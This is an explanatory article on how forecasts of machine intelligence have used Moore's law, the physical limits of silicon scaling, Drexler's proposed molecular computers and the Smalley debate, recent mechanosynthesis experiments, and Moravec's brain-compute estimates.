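# Moore's law and nanotechnology in forecasts of machine intelligence

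## What Moore's law says, where silicon runs out, and how forecasts use both

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, which has been about two years since 1975. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965. Since the 1980s, forecasters of machine intelligence have used it to predict when computers will be as capable as a human brain. The predicted dates often fall after the forecasters expect silicon chips to stop improving, so the forecasters also name a successor technology, a device or material that would continue the growth. They often name nanotechnology, the building of devices a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across.

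The argument claims that computing power keeps growing, that new materials make it grow, and that enough of it produces intelligence. Each claim needs its own evidence, because chips could keep improving without new materials, and a computer as fast as a brain could still lack any program that thinks.

### The observation of 1965 and the revision of 1975

Moore's original claim was about cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) considers how many components (transistors, resistors, diodes, capacitors) a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more thinly. But each added component also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the whole chip, so past some size the share of working chips falls and the cost per component rises again. *1995 SPIE Speech* (Moore, 1995) puts the cheapest number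 of components per chip near ten for 1962. By 1965 it was 50, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had been roughly doubling every year, and ten more years of doubling gave a projection of 65,000 components for 1975.

Moore's extrapolation held, although he based it on very little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online history of the article, he drew his line through five points. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts only four real ones, at 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, because the 1959 point is a single component from before integrated circuits existed.

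Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth in chip complexity into its sources to see which could continue. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, mostly in wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought this cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without it, he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since a factor of 640 in sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years.

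### Four quantities under one name

People have since attached Moore's name to at least four different quantities. Two of them are the number of components per chip, which he plotted, and the cost per component, which he wanted to minimise. The cost per component does not automatically fall as the number rises, since a chip with twice the transistors could also cost twice as much to make. But it did fall for decades, as Dick James describes in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Each new generation of manufacturing cut linear dimensions by 30%, which reduced the area to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it had been and so doubled the density. The cost per transistor dropped by 20 to 30% a year.

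Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. It rose because smaller transistors switch faster. A forecast of affordable brain-scale hardware needs computation per dollar, called price-performance when the dollars are adjusted for inflation. Moore's 1965 graphs did not show it. Computation per dollar depends on the other three quantities and on how well designers and programmers turn transistors into useful operations.

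It hardly mattered which of the four a forecaster cited while all of them improved together, but then clock speeds stalled. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because of the cooling it would have needed. Industry consensus estimates had predicted 10 gigahertz for processors of the 45-nanometre generation, which actually ran at 3 to 4. Component counts kept rising, but the extra transistors were used to put more processors on each chip, which helps in full only where programmers can divide the work among them. Extrapolating clock speeds from 2000 therefore gives a very different computer for 2020 than extrapolating transistor counts, though both extrapolations go by the name of Moore's law.

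### Why a smaller transistor was a better one

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current can pass from one terminal, the source, through a strip of silicon called the channel to another terminal, the drain. Above the channel, behind a thin layer of insulator, sits the gate. With no voltage on the gate, an energy barrier holds nearly all the electrons back at the source. Voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, and at the threshold voltage a significant current starts to flow. CMOS, the silicon technology in almost all processors, pairs transistors that respond to the gate in opposite ways, so that one of the two is always off while the circuit rests. Most of the power therefore went into switching:

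P = a C V² f

Here C is the capacitance of the circuit (the charge its gates and wires store per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and a is the fraction of the circuit that switches each cycle. Each switching event uses energy in proportion to C V², and the number of events per second is proportional to f. Voltage affects power the most because it is squared.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out what happens when a transistor shrinks in proportion. They divided its voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor, and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by that factor. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the transistor behaves like a scaled-down version of the original.

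Take a factor of two. The gate has a quarter of the area but an insulator half as thick, so its capacitance halves. The voltage halves. The circuit switches in half the time, so the clock can run twice as fast. The power of the new transistor is

a × (C/2) × (V/2)² × 2f = P/4

and it occupies a quarter of the area. Four such transistors fit where one stood, each runs at double speed, and the chip gives off no more heat than before. That is eight times as much switching per second from the same silicon and the same power. The IBM group checked the rule on real devices with a factor of five, shrinking the insulator from 100 nanometres to 20, and the measured currents matched once they rescaled the axes by five.

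Everything depends on lowering the voltage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, derived the rules for shrinking at a fixed voltage, and the comparison for a halving of all dimensions looks like this:

| Quantity | Voltage halves too | Voltage stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 1/2 | × 1/2 |
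| Clock frequency | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | × 1/4 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 4 | × 4 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 4 |

Component counts kept rising after Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, though designers had to hold clock speeds down and keep parts of the chip switched off. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it presents Dennard scaling as necessary, though not sufficient, for Moore's law to run over many decades. It argues that a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt.

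### Where engineers expected silicon to stop

Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor that is off still passes a little current, since a few electrons at the source always have enough thermal energy to clear the barrier. Dennard's group noted in 1974 that this behaviour does not scale. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, found that every cut of 0.1 volt in the threshold voltage multiplies the leakage by about ten. For a chip with 100 million transistors, he concluded that the threshold could not go much below 0.2 volts, nor the supply much below 1 volt. The insulator under the gate leaks as well. Once it is only a few atoms thick, electrons pass through it by quantum tunnelling, and lowering the voltage barely helps. Taur put the minimum thickness for silicon dioxide at 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres.

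Heat was a concern from the start. Moore wrote that if a standard computer of 1965 shrank to the volume of its components alone, one would expect it to "glow brightly". He dismissed the problem for integrated circuits, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component and because smaller structures can run faster at the same power per unit area. The second reason anticipates Dennard and fails when the voltage stays fixed. Even then, heat is more a practical limit than a physical one. According to *Quantum Information Science from the Perspective of a Device and Materials Engineer*, the industry's roadmap projected 30 watts per square centimetre for 2007, while a laboratory had long since removed 1,000 from a silicon chip, though with plumbing that few buyers would want in a computer.

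Shrinking a chip's components speeds up its transistors but not its wires. Halving every dimension of a wire doubles its resistance, because its cross-section falls to a quarter while its length falls only to a half. Its capacitance halves, so the time a signal needs to travel along it, which is proportional to the product of the two, stays the same, while the transistors become twice as fast. Dennard and colleagues described this in 1974 and considered it a minor problem at the sizes then in use. According to Markov, by 2014 wires accounted for most of the delay in a circuit, and 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips did no computing and only boosted signals. In very narrow copper wires, electrons also scatter off the surfaces, which raises the copper's resistivity.

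The size of atoms also causes problems. When an insulator is several atoms thick, a few missing atoms change how the transistor performs, as does the random position of impurity atoms in the channel. No two transistors on the chip are quite alike, so designers have to set the voltage to allow for the poor ones. Dennard and colleagues reported in 2006 that ordinary manufacturing already produced a tenfold spread in leakage, equivalent to a spread of about 0.1 volt in threshold voltage. In their model, a chip without this variation could do the same work at the same speed with half the energy.

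The cost of factories could stop the trend even while smaller transistors still worked. Some fifty years after Moore's article, Brooks put the cost of a chip factory at about $7 billion. A company will build the next one only if it expects to sell enough chips to pay for it. Markov notes that the cost of design had also doubled within a few years, making it too expensive for chips with a small market. Moore defined his trend by the lowest cost per component, so a generation of chips that is denser but no cheaper per transistor departs from the law in its original sense.

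The Landauer limit is the only item here that comes from thermodynamics alone. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer considered a device that sets a bit to one, whatever its previous value. This reduces two possible states to a single state, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which Landauer called negligible compared with the heat that real components gave off. The limit also applies only to erasing information. Landauer held in *Information Is Physical* that no step of a computation unavoidably uses up energy. A "reversible" computer, which never discards information, could in principle give off less heat than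 the limit, though Markov found that circuits built on this idea did not scale to useful sizes.

The calculated limits kept changing, which bears on how seriously a forecaster should have taken them. *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, a National Academies analysis from the 1990s, gave about 100 nanometres as the shortest workable channel for a standard silicon transistor, or 50 with a different distribution of impurities. In 2002, Taur projected 20 nanometres, and close to 10 for chips kept cold. Both calculations could be correct, because the older one assumed an insulator 3 nanometres thick and a particular device shape, and engineers changed both. *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies* (2001) sensibly concluded that scaling has many end points, since a memory cell tolerates far less leakage than a fast processor.

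Tunnelling is the clearest example of a limit that engineers got around by changing materials. In *MOS Scaling*, the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr calculated where silicon dioxide would fail as an insulator and called for replacements with a higher dielectric constant. Such a material can be thicker and still give the gate the same control over the channel. Manufacturers later adopted it, along with fin-shaped transistors whose gate wraps around the channel. They replaced the silicon dioxide but kept the silicon channel. The voltage limit, however, did hold, much as Taur said it would, and it ended the growth of clock speeds. Bounds from pure physics are too loose to be useful here. Markov cites two that would allow Moore's law another 150 and 600 years, compared with 10 to 20 years in the industry's own roadmap in 2014.

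### The forecast as four premises

Forecasts that run from chips to machine intelligence differ in their numbers but share a skeleton of four premises:

1. A brain-compute estimate: a figure for the operations per second that a computer would need to match what a human brain does.
2. A growth rate: the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every so many years.
3. A successor technology: when silicon stops improving, something else takes over and keeps up the pace.
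4. Software: programs that turn the hardware into intelligence exist by the time the hardware does.

The estimate and the growth rate give a date by simple arithmetic. If a given sum buys A operations per second today and the amount doubles every T years, then after t years it buys A × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the amount needed and solving for t gives

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(needed / available)

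Suppose, for illustration, that a brain corresponds to 10¹⁵ operations per second and that $1,000 buys 10⁹ operations per second today. Closing that millionfold gap would take 19.9 doublings, which is about 40 years if the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every two years, or about 30 if it doubles every eighteen months.

If the brain estimate is a thousand times too low, the true figure is 10¹⁸. Because log₂(1,000) is just under ten, the error adds only about ten doublings, or 20 years at the two-year pace. If the estimate is a thousand times too high, the date comes 20 years sooner. A forecaster can therefore be unsure of the brain estimate by a factor of a million, from 10¹² to 10¹⁸, and still name a window of 20 to 60 years from now.

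Forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time, which multiplies the whole wait. If it goes from two years to four, a wait of 40 years becomes 80, and Moore's 1975 revision also doubled the doubling time. The premise that another technology will succeed silicon matters for the same reason. If silicon in the example has ten doublings left and nothing follows it, $1,000 never buys more than 10¹² operations per second, and the formula has no solution. If a successor arrives on time but doubles only every four years, the wait is 60 years, with 20 on silicon and 40 on the new technology.

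A buyer who spends $1 million instead of $1,000 gets a thousand times the computing power without waiting for ten doublings, provided that the work can be divided among many machines. The formula predicts only when the hardware will be available. If the software takes longer, the date of machine intelligence depends on the software instead. If somebody finds a method that does the brain's work with a thousandth of the operations, sufficient hardware will be available ten doublings earlier.

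## Molecular machines proposed as computers, 1959 to 2006

The idea of computers with molecule-sized parts is older than Moore's article. Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the text of a talk he gave in December 1959, asked why computers had to fill rooms. He wanted wires 10 or 100 atoms in diameter and circuits a few hundred nanometres across. He thought that a computer with millions of times as many elements could make judgments, choose its own methods of calculation and recognise a face, as a brain does. Such a machine would need much smaller parts, because with those of 1959 it would be the size of the Pentagon. The world might not hold enough germanium for its transistors, and signals would take too long to cross it even at the speed of light.

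Feynman suggested several ways to make his miniature computer. One was to evaporate conductors and insulators onto a surface layer by layer. Another was to have machine tools make copies of themselves at a quarter of the size, and to repeat this until a billion tiny lathes worked side by side. He imagined arranging atoms one by one only "in the great future", and then only in chemically stable patterns. Chip makers reached his dimensions without placing single atoms, using a descendant of the first method. A copper atom is about a quarter of a nanometre across, so his wires, 10 to 100 atoms wide, would measure 2.5 to 25 nanometres. The narrowest wires on today's silicon chips fall within that range.

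### Drexler's assemblers and the millionfold speed-up

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed designing proteins as parts for molecular machinery that would build things atom by atom. The machinery would hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions, and he expected it to bring great advances in computers. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the idea to a general audience. The book centers on the assembler, a molecular machine that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen places. An assembler could also build another assembler, so their number could double repeatedly and their products could become very cheap.

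Drexler argued that even a mechanical computer would be fast if built at the molecular scale. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth as far to go, so they would arrive in a tenth of the time that signals took in an electronic computer of 1986. He expected electronic computers built with the same precision to be faster still.

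The chapter on thinking machines applies similar reasoning to the brain. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres per second, and a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, takes about a thousandth of a second to respond. Electronic parts are roughly a million times faster on both counts. A device that copied the brain's structure in such parts could therefore think roughly a million times as fast as a person, completing a year's thought in 32 seconds. This estimate applies only once somebody has the structure to copy, and it does not measure how hard it would be to make the first such machine.

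### How rod logic computes

Drexler worked out a mechanical computer in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). His thesis advisor was Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Drexler chose mechanical parts because he could calculate their behaviour with the models then available.

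In this design, called rod logic, a signal is the position of a stiff rod about a nanometre thick that slides in a channel. Pushed in, the rod stands for 1, and pulled out it stands for 0. The rods carry knobs. As Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, describes it in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, one knobbed rod crosses another at right angles, and the position of the first determines whether the second can move. Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015) explains the simplest gate, an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It works in a cycle:

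1. Both rods start in the out position.
2. The input rod moves in if the input is 1 and stays out if it is 0.
3. The drive pushes on the output rod. If the input rod is in, its knob stands in the way and the output rod stays out. If the input rod is out, the output rod slides in.
4. Other rods respond to the position of the output rod.
5. The drive pulls the output rod back, and then the input rod, ready for the next cycle.

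An output rod can cross several input rods, and it moves only if none of them blocks it. With two inputs that block when pushed in, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 0. This is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from enough NOR gates. Moving the knob along an input rod makes the rod block when it is out rather than when it is pushed in. With both knobs moved this way, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is an AND gate.

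Heat makes the rods jiggle, so a knob can be in the wrong place when another rod tests for it. Stiffer rods and wider margins reduce these errors but take up more space or reduce speed. Drexler's chapter covers the error rates, registers for storing bits, the oscillating rods that act as a clock, and cooling.

According to Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the design performs about 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt at a clock rate of about a gigahertz, and gives off about 10¹² watts per cubic metre. One processor running a billion instructions per second would use a ten-millionth of a watt and fit in a cube just under half a micrometre on a side. If a brain corresponds to 10¹⁵ operations per second, the previous section's illustrative figure, and each instruction counts as one operation, a computer matching the brain would use a tenth of a watt. It would fill a cube about 46 micrometres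 on a side, roughly the width of a fine hair. Running it a million times faster than a brain, as in *Engines of Creation*, would take 100 kilowatts.

At that density, a solid cubic centimetre would give off a megawatt of heat, so a large machine would need coolant channels throughout. *Nanosystems* proposes a branching network of them.

In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated that a gate gives off about 10⁻²¹ joules of heat each time one rod locks another. This is about a third of the Landauer limit at room temperature, but that limit applies only to erasing information, and a rod that returns by the path it came erases none.

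All of these numbers are calculated. Freitas called rod logic perhaps the best-characterised mechanical nanocomputer, "though not yet built", and nobody has built one since.

### Better hardware and a way to read the brain

Nanotechnology had two uses in forecasts of machine intelligence, the first as the successor to silicon electronics. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* is a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with two co-authors. In it, John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, warned that electronics might be less than ten years from "hitting the wall". He said molecular devices would be a thousand times faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. Clock speeds stalled about thirteen years later, but no molecular device replaced silicon.

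The second use was to obtain the software. Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* that machines the size of viruses could examine a brain cell by cell and, where necessary, molecule by molecule. Engineers would then reproduce the pattern of connections with faster parts. He argued that they would not need to understand how the brain thinks, any more than a photocopier needs to read a page to reproduce it. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) also has a section on scanning the brain with nanobots.

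A forecast that needs molecular machines only for hardware can substitute any other technology that makes computing cheap enough. Scanning a brain with nanobots is harder to replace. It also demands much more of the machines, which would have to work among living cells and report what they find, whereas a rod-logic computer could sit in a sealed box. Copying a brain this way also requires knowing which details of a nerve cell matter, and better scanning alone does not settle that. If molecular machines never arrive, a forecaster who relied on them for both hardware and scanning loses the fourth premise, software, along with the third.

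### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow molecule of 60 carbon atoms. He argued against them in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, quotes him as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

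A chemical reaction involves several atoms within about a nanometre, and Smalley argued that an assembler would need a separate manipulator to control each one. Because manipulators are themselves made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. He also argued that they would be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a manipulator strongly enough to be carried may not detach at its destination. Feynman had expected a version of this second problem in 1959, when he warned that a nut would cling to its bolt at small scales.

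Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle, who quote the line in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that both objections concern mechanosynthesis, the building of molecules by mechanically positioning their parts, rather than self-replication. The distinction is valid, but it helps Drexler's case less than it may seem to, because his assemblers were supposed to replicate by mechanosynthesis.

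Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter published by the Foresight Institute. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's machines for building proteins), "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". In his account, a tool holds one reactive molecule and brings it to the right spot, where ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction.

*Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter that December with a reply from Smalley and a further letter from each man. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but enzymes work in water, and he asked how a machine that depended on water could make materials such as silicon or steel. He added that pushing two molecules together along a few directions would not control a reaction,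 because many surrounding atoms must also move in the right way. Drexler answered that his proposals used no enzymes or solvent, and instead described a miniature factory in which conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in a vacuum.

Each of these objections excludes something narrower than molecular manufacturing:

| Objection | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
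| Fat fingers | Gripping every atom in a reaction separately | One tool carrying one reactive group, while the surface holds the other atoms |
| Sticky fingers | A universal gripper that picks up and releases any atom | Transfers in which the group binds more strongly to its destination than to the tool |
| Water | Enzyme-like machines making products that water would destroy | Reactions in a vacuum |

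The middle row still points to a problem for Drexler. If every transfer needs a favourable balance of bond strengths, someone has to design and test each kind of step, and some structures may have no workable sequence of steps. Smalley's point about pushing molecules together was harder to settle by argument because it depends on how particular reactions behave. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. That was a fair reply to one objection, but he still had no experiment to support his proposal.

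The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 at the request of Congress. Its report, *A Matter of Size*, did not rule the technology out. The committee accepted that the performance of such systems could be calculated in theory, but found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions they would manage, how often they would fail, how fast and efficient they would be, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. These findings leave nanotechnology as a possible successor to silicon but give forecasters no basis for the date and doubling time they need.

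### What designers and laboratories have produced since

According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would exist within 30 years. None exists today. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler partly blamed American politics, which he said had made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, an early enthusiast for the book, disagrees. In the July 2026 update of his online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), he writes that even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up with projects that were wetter and more random than rigid machines, "in a word, chemical". He does not think they were too stupid or too conservative to see the alternative.

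Designs for mechanical logic have continued on paper. In 2018 Merkle, Freitas and colleagues described a computer made only of links and rotary joints, which avoids the friction of sliding rods. They used a simulation-based estimate that each joint loses about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per operation at 100 megahertz, around a millionth of the Landauer limit. The estimate excludes the clock, the drive and any erasing of bits. A more recent design, in a code repository titled *rod logic*, specifies the atoms of the parts, with a housing of ordinary diamond and rods of lonsdaleite, a hexagonal form of diamond. The mismatch in atomic spacing gives the designer more control over how strongly the rods and housing attract each other. According to the repository, a single unwanted chemical bond might stop the machine.

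Researchers have built a few simple mechanical devices. Freitas mentions an IBM group in Zurich that pushed buckminsterfullerene molecules along steps in a copper surface in 1996, like beads on an abacus, and a molecular gate from 1997 that used sliding parts. Atomically precise fabrication has gone further with electronics. Researchers can use electrons from a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, then let phosphorus settle in the gaps. They have made single-atom transistors this way.

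The closest work to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose papers Merkle and Freitas co-wrote with others. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the electrons that tunnel across the gap, but the operator rarely knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. The company's method reverses this arrangement. The probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and the sharp objects are molecules standing on the surface below. As the probe passes over each molecule, the molecule produces an image of the probe's end and can then react with that end.

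The molecules have three legs, a rigid cage and, at the top, two carbon atoms capped with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a reactive end. The operators then set the voltage to zero and moved the probe closer in steps of 50 picometres, a fraction of an atom's width, checking for a change after each approach. In 27 of 28 trials, the molecule removed the single hydrogen atom the operators had aimed at. Mechanical motion along one direction was enough to control the reaction. This is strong evidence, at least for reactions this simple, against Smalley's claim that such motion could not control a reaction.

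The sticky-finger problem returned when experimenters tried to add atoms, and they could now measure it. The two carbon atoms should leave the tool and stay on the silicon, but the bond that has to break is about as strong as the bond that has to hold. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon the carbon transferred in only 107 of 197 attempts, and that the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool to remove silicon. It had shorter legs, and a carbon atom replaced the germanium atom that had joined the carbon pair to the cage. It succeeded in all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin.

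Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, improved the placement of carbon by covering the silicon with hydrogen and exposing only the two reactive sites where each carbon pair should land. At 4 kelvin this worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and extended some pairs into chains of four atoms. The choice of tool and surface can therefore overcome stickiness when reactions are carried out one at a time.

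These results come from the company's own laboratory and are very far from a computer. Building two four-carbon chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84%, so an unbroken run succeeds about 70% of the time. If each step had a 93% success rate, a hundred steps would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Blue and colleagues showed a first form of repair by removing a stray silicon atom, but long sequences would need such repairs routinely. If the rod-logic processor described earlier were solid diamond, it would contain about 18 billion carbon atoms, a billion times as many as the X. Cowie and colleagues name molecular-scale electronics and silicon quantum devices as intended uses and do not mention mechanical computers.

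## Moravec and Bostrom date the arrival of brain-scale hardware, 1988 to 1998

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent more than two decades estimating how much computing power would match a human brain and when people could afford it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used Moravec's figure as the low end of his own range.

Moravec began working on simple computer vision in the early 1970s, using a mainframe far too slow to do it in real time. As he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his advisor, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations per second. The computers available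 to AI researchers ran at about 10⁶. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he based his estimate on the retina instead of switch counts.

### What the retina computes

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose it because researchers understood it well and because robot-vision programs already did similar work. Its 100 million or so nerve cells reduce the image to signals on the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. Matching the retina therefore takes

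10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS.

This calculation is based on what the tissue accomplishes rather than how its cells do it, which makes an enormous difference to the result. A Physics Forums discussion that shares Moravec's title, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 magazine article in which John Stevens estimated the computing needed to simulate the cells themselves. He wrote that a Cray supercomputer would take at least several minutes to simulate ten milliseconds of a single retinal cell's activity. At that rate, simulating all 100 million cells in real time would take roughly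 a trillion Crays. In *The Universal Robot*, which restates the 1988 figures, one Cray 2 is enough for the whole retina.

Working from function also protects the estimate against some objections. One commenter on the 1998 paper argued that structures inside each neuron might do some of the computing, which would raise the figure at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from the retina's output, to which every relevant mechanism had already contributed. That is a good answer for the retina, but for most of the brain nobody had an equivalent program whose instructions could be counted. His total allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. The total assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time.

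### From one retina to a whole brain

The weakest step is the multiplication by 100,000. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which raised the result to 10¹⁴. The 1998 paper gives neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by those counts would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10¹², a hundredth of the result from volume.

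The volumes are also imprecise. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is below 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain is more than 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina would have to be about 5.5 millimetres on a side.

The journal also published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a series of exchanges between Moravec and his readers. In it Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same volume. He also preferred to scale up from the retina by neuron count, which gave a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but his factor is smaller than Moravec's and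 would lower the estimate.

Sandberg's alternative calculation gave a higher estimate of what the brain needs, 10¹⁶ instructions per second. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, each linked to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. He then assumed 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal.

Moravec replied that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones with the same material and energy, so volume is the better guide. He also disliked counting signals, because the same number can produce very different amounts of useful computation. He accepted that the retina was untypical but could not say whether this made his brain estimate too high or too low. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely because vision matters so much, in which case the estimate is too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent,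 and evolution may have found better designs for the rest of the brain without that constraint, in which case the estimate is too low. The essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* repeats the figure of 100 million MIPS but calls the step to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

### Memory and chess as checks

Moravec thought two other comparisons supported his number. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he assumed that each stores one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Computers had kept close to one megabyte of memory per MIPS throughout their history, and by his estimates the brain had the same ratio. The agreement is weak evidence. Moravec explained that computers keep this ratio because customers want machines that respond at a human pace, and he gave examples of computers and animals that probably depart from it. The figure of one byte per synapse was also a guess, though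 Sandberg thought experience with neural models supported it.

The second comparison used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, since brains did not evolve for it. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain's capacity were 10¹⁶ instructions per second, Kasparov would be using one part in 3,000, which is hardly less plausible. Kasparov and Deep Blue also chose their moves in very different ways, so equal results do not imply equal amounts of computation.

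### When a brain would cost $1,000

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's computing power, and that their successors ten years later would exceed it. He did not expect anybody to use these machines for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists needed them for physical simulations, and people could already do the work of a humanlike machine. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

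Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900. It rose a thousandfold by 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and the doubling time seemed to be down to 12 months by the late 1990s. Personal computers of 1999 were about a million times too weak to match the human brain, a gap of 20 doublings. If each doubling took 12 months, $1,000 would buy enough computing power in 2019; if each took 18 months, it would do so in 2029. Moravec gave the 2020s as his forecast, and elsewhere in the paper "before 2030". At the older pace of two years, the date would be 2039, so his forecast depended on the recent acceleration lasting for decades.

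Moravec's earlier date is disputed. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue written to criticize this kind of forecast, a character named Moravec uses *Mind Children* to predict human-level AI for about 2010. According to the book, if the rate of hardware improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The book also has a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028.

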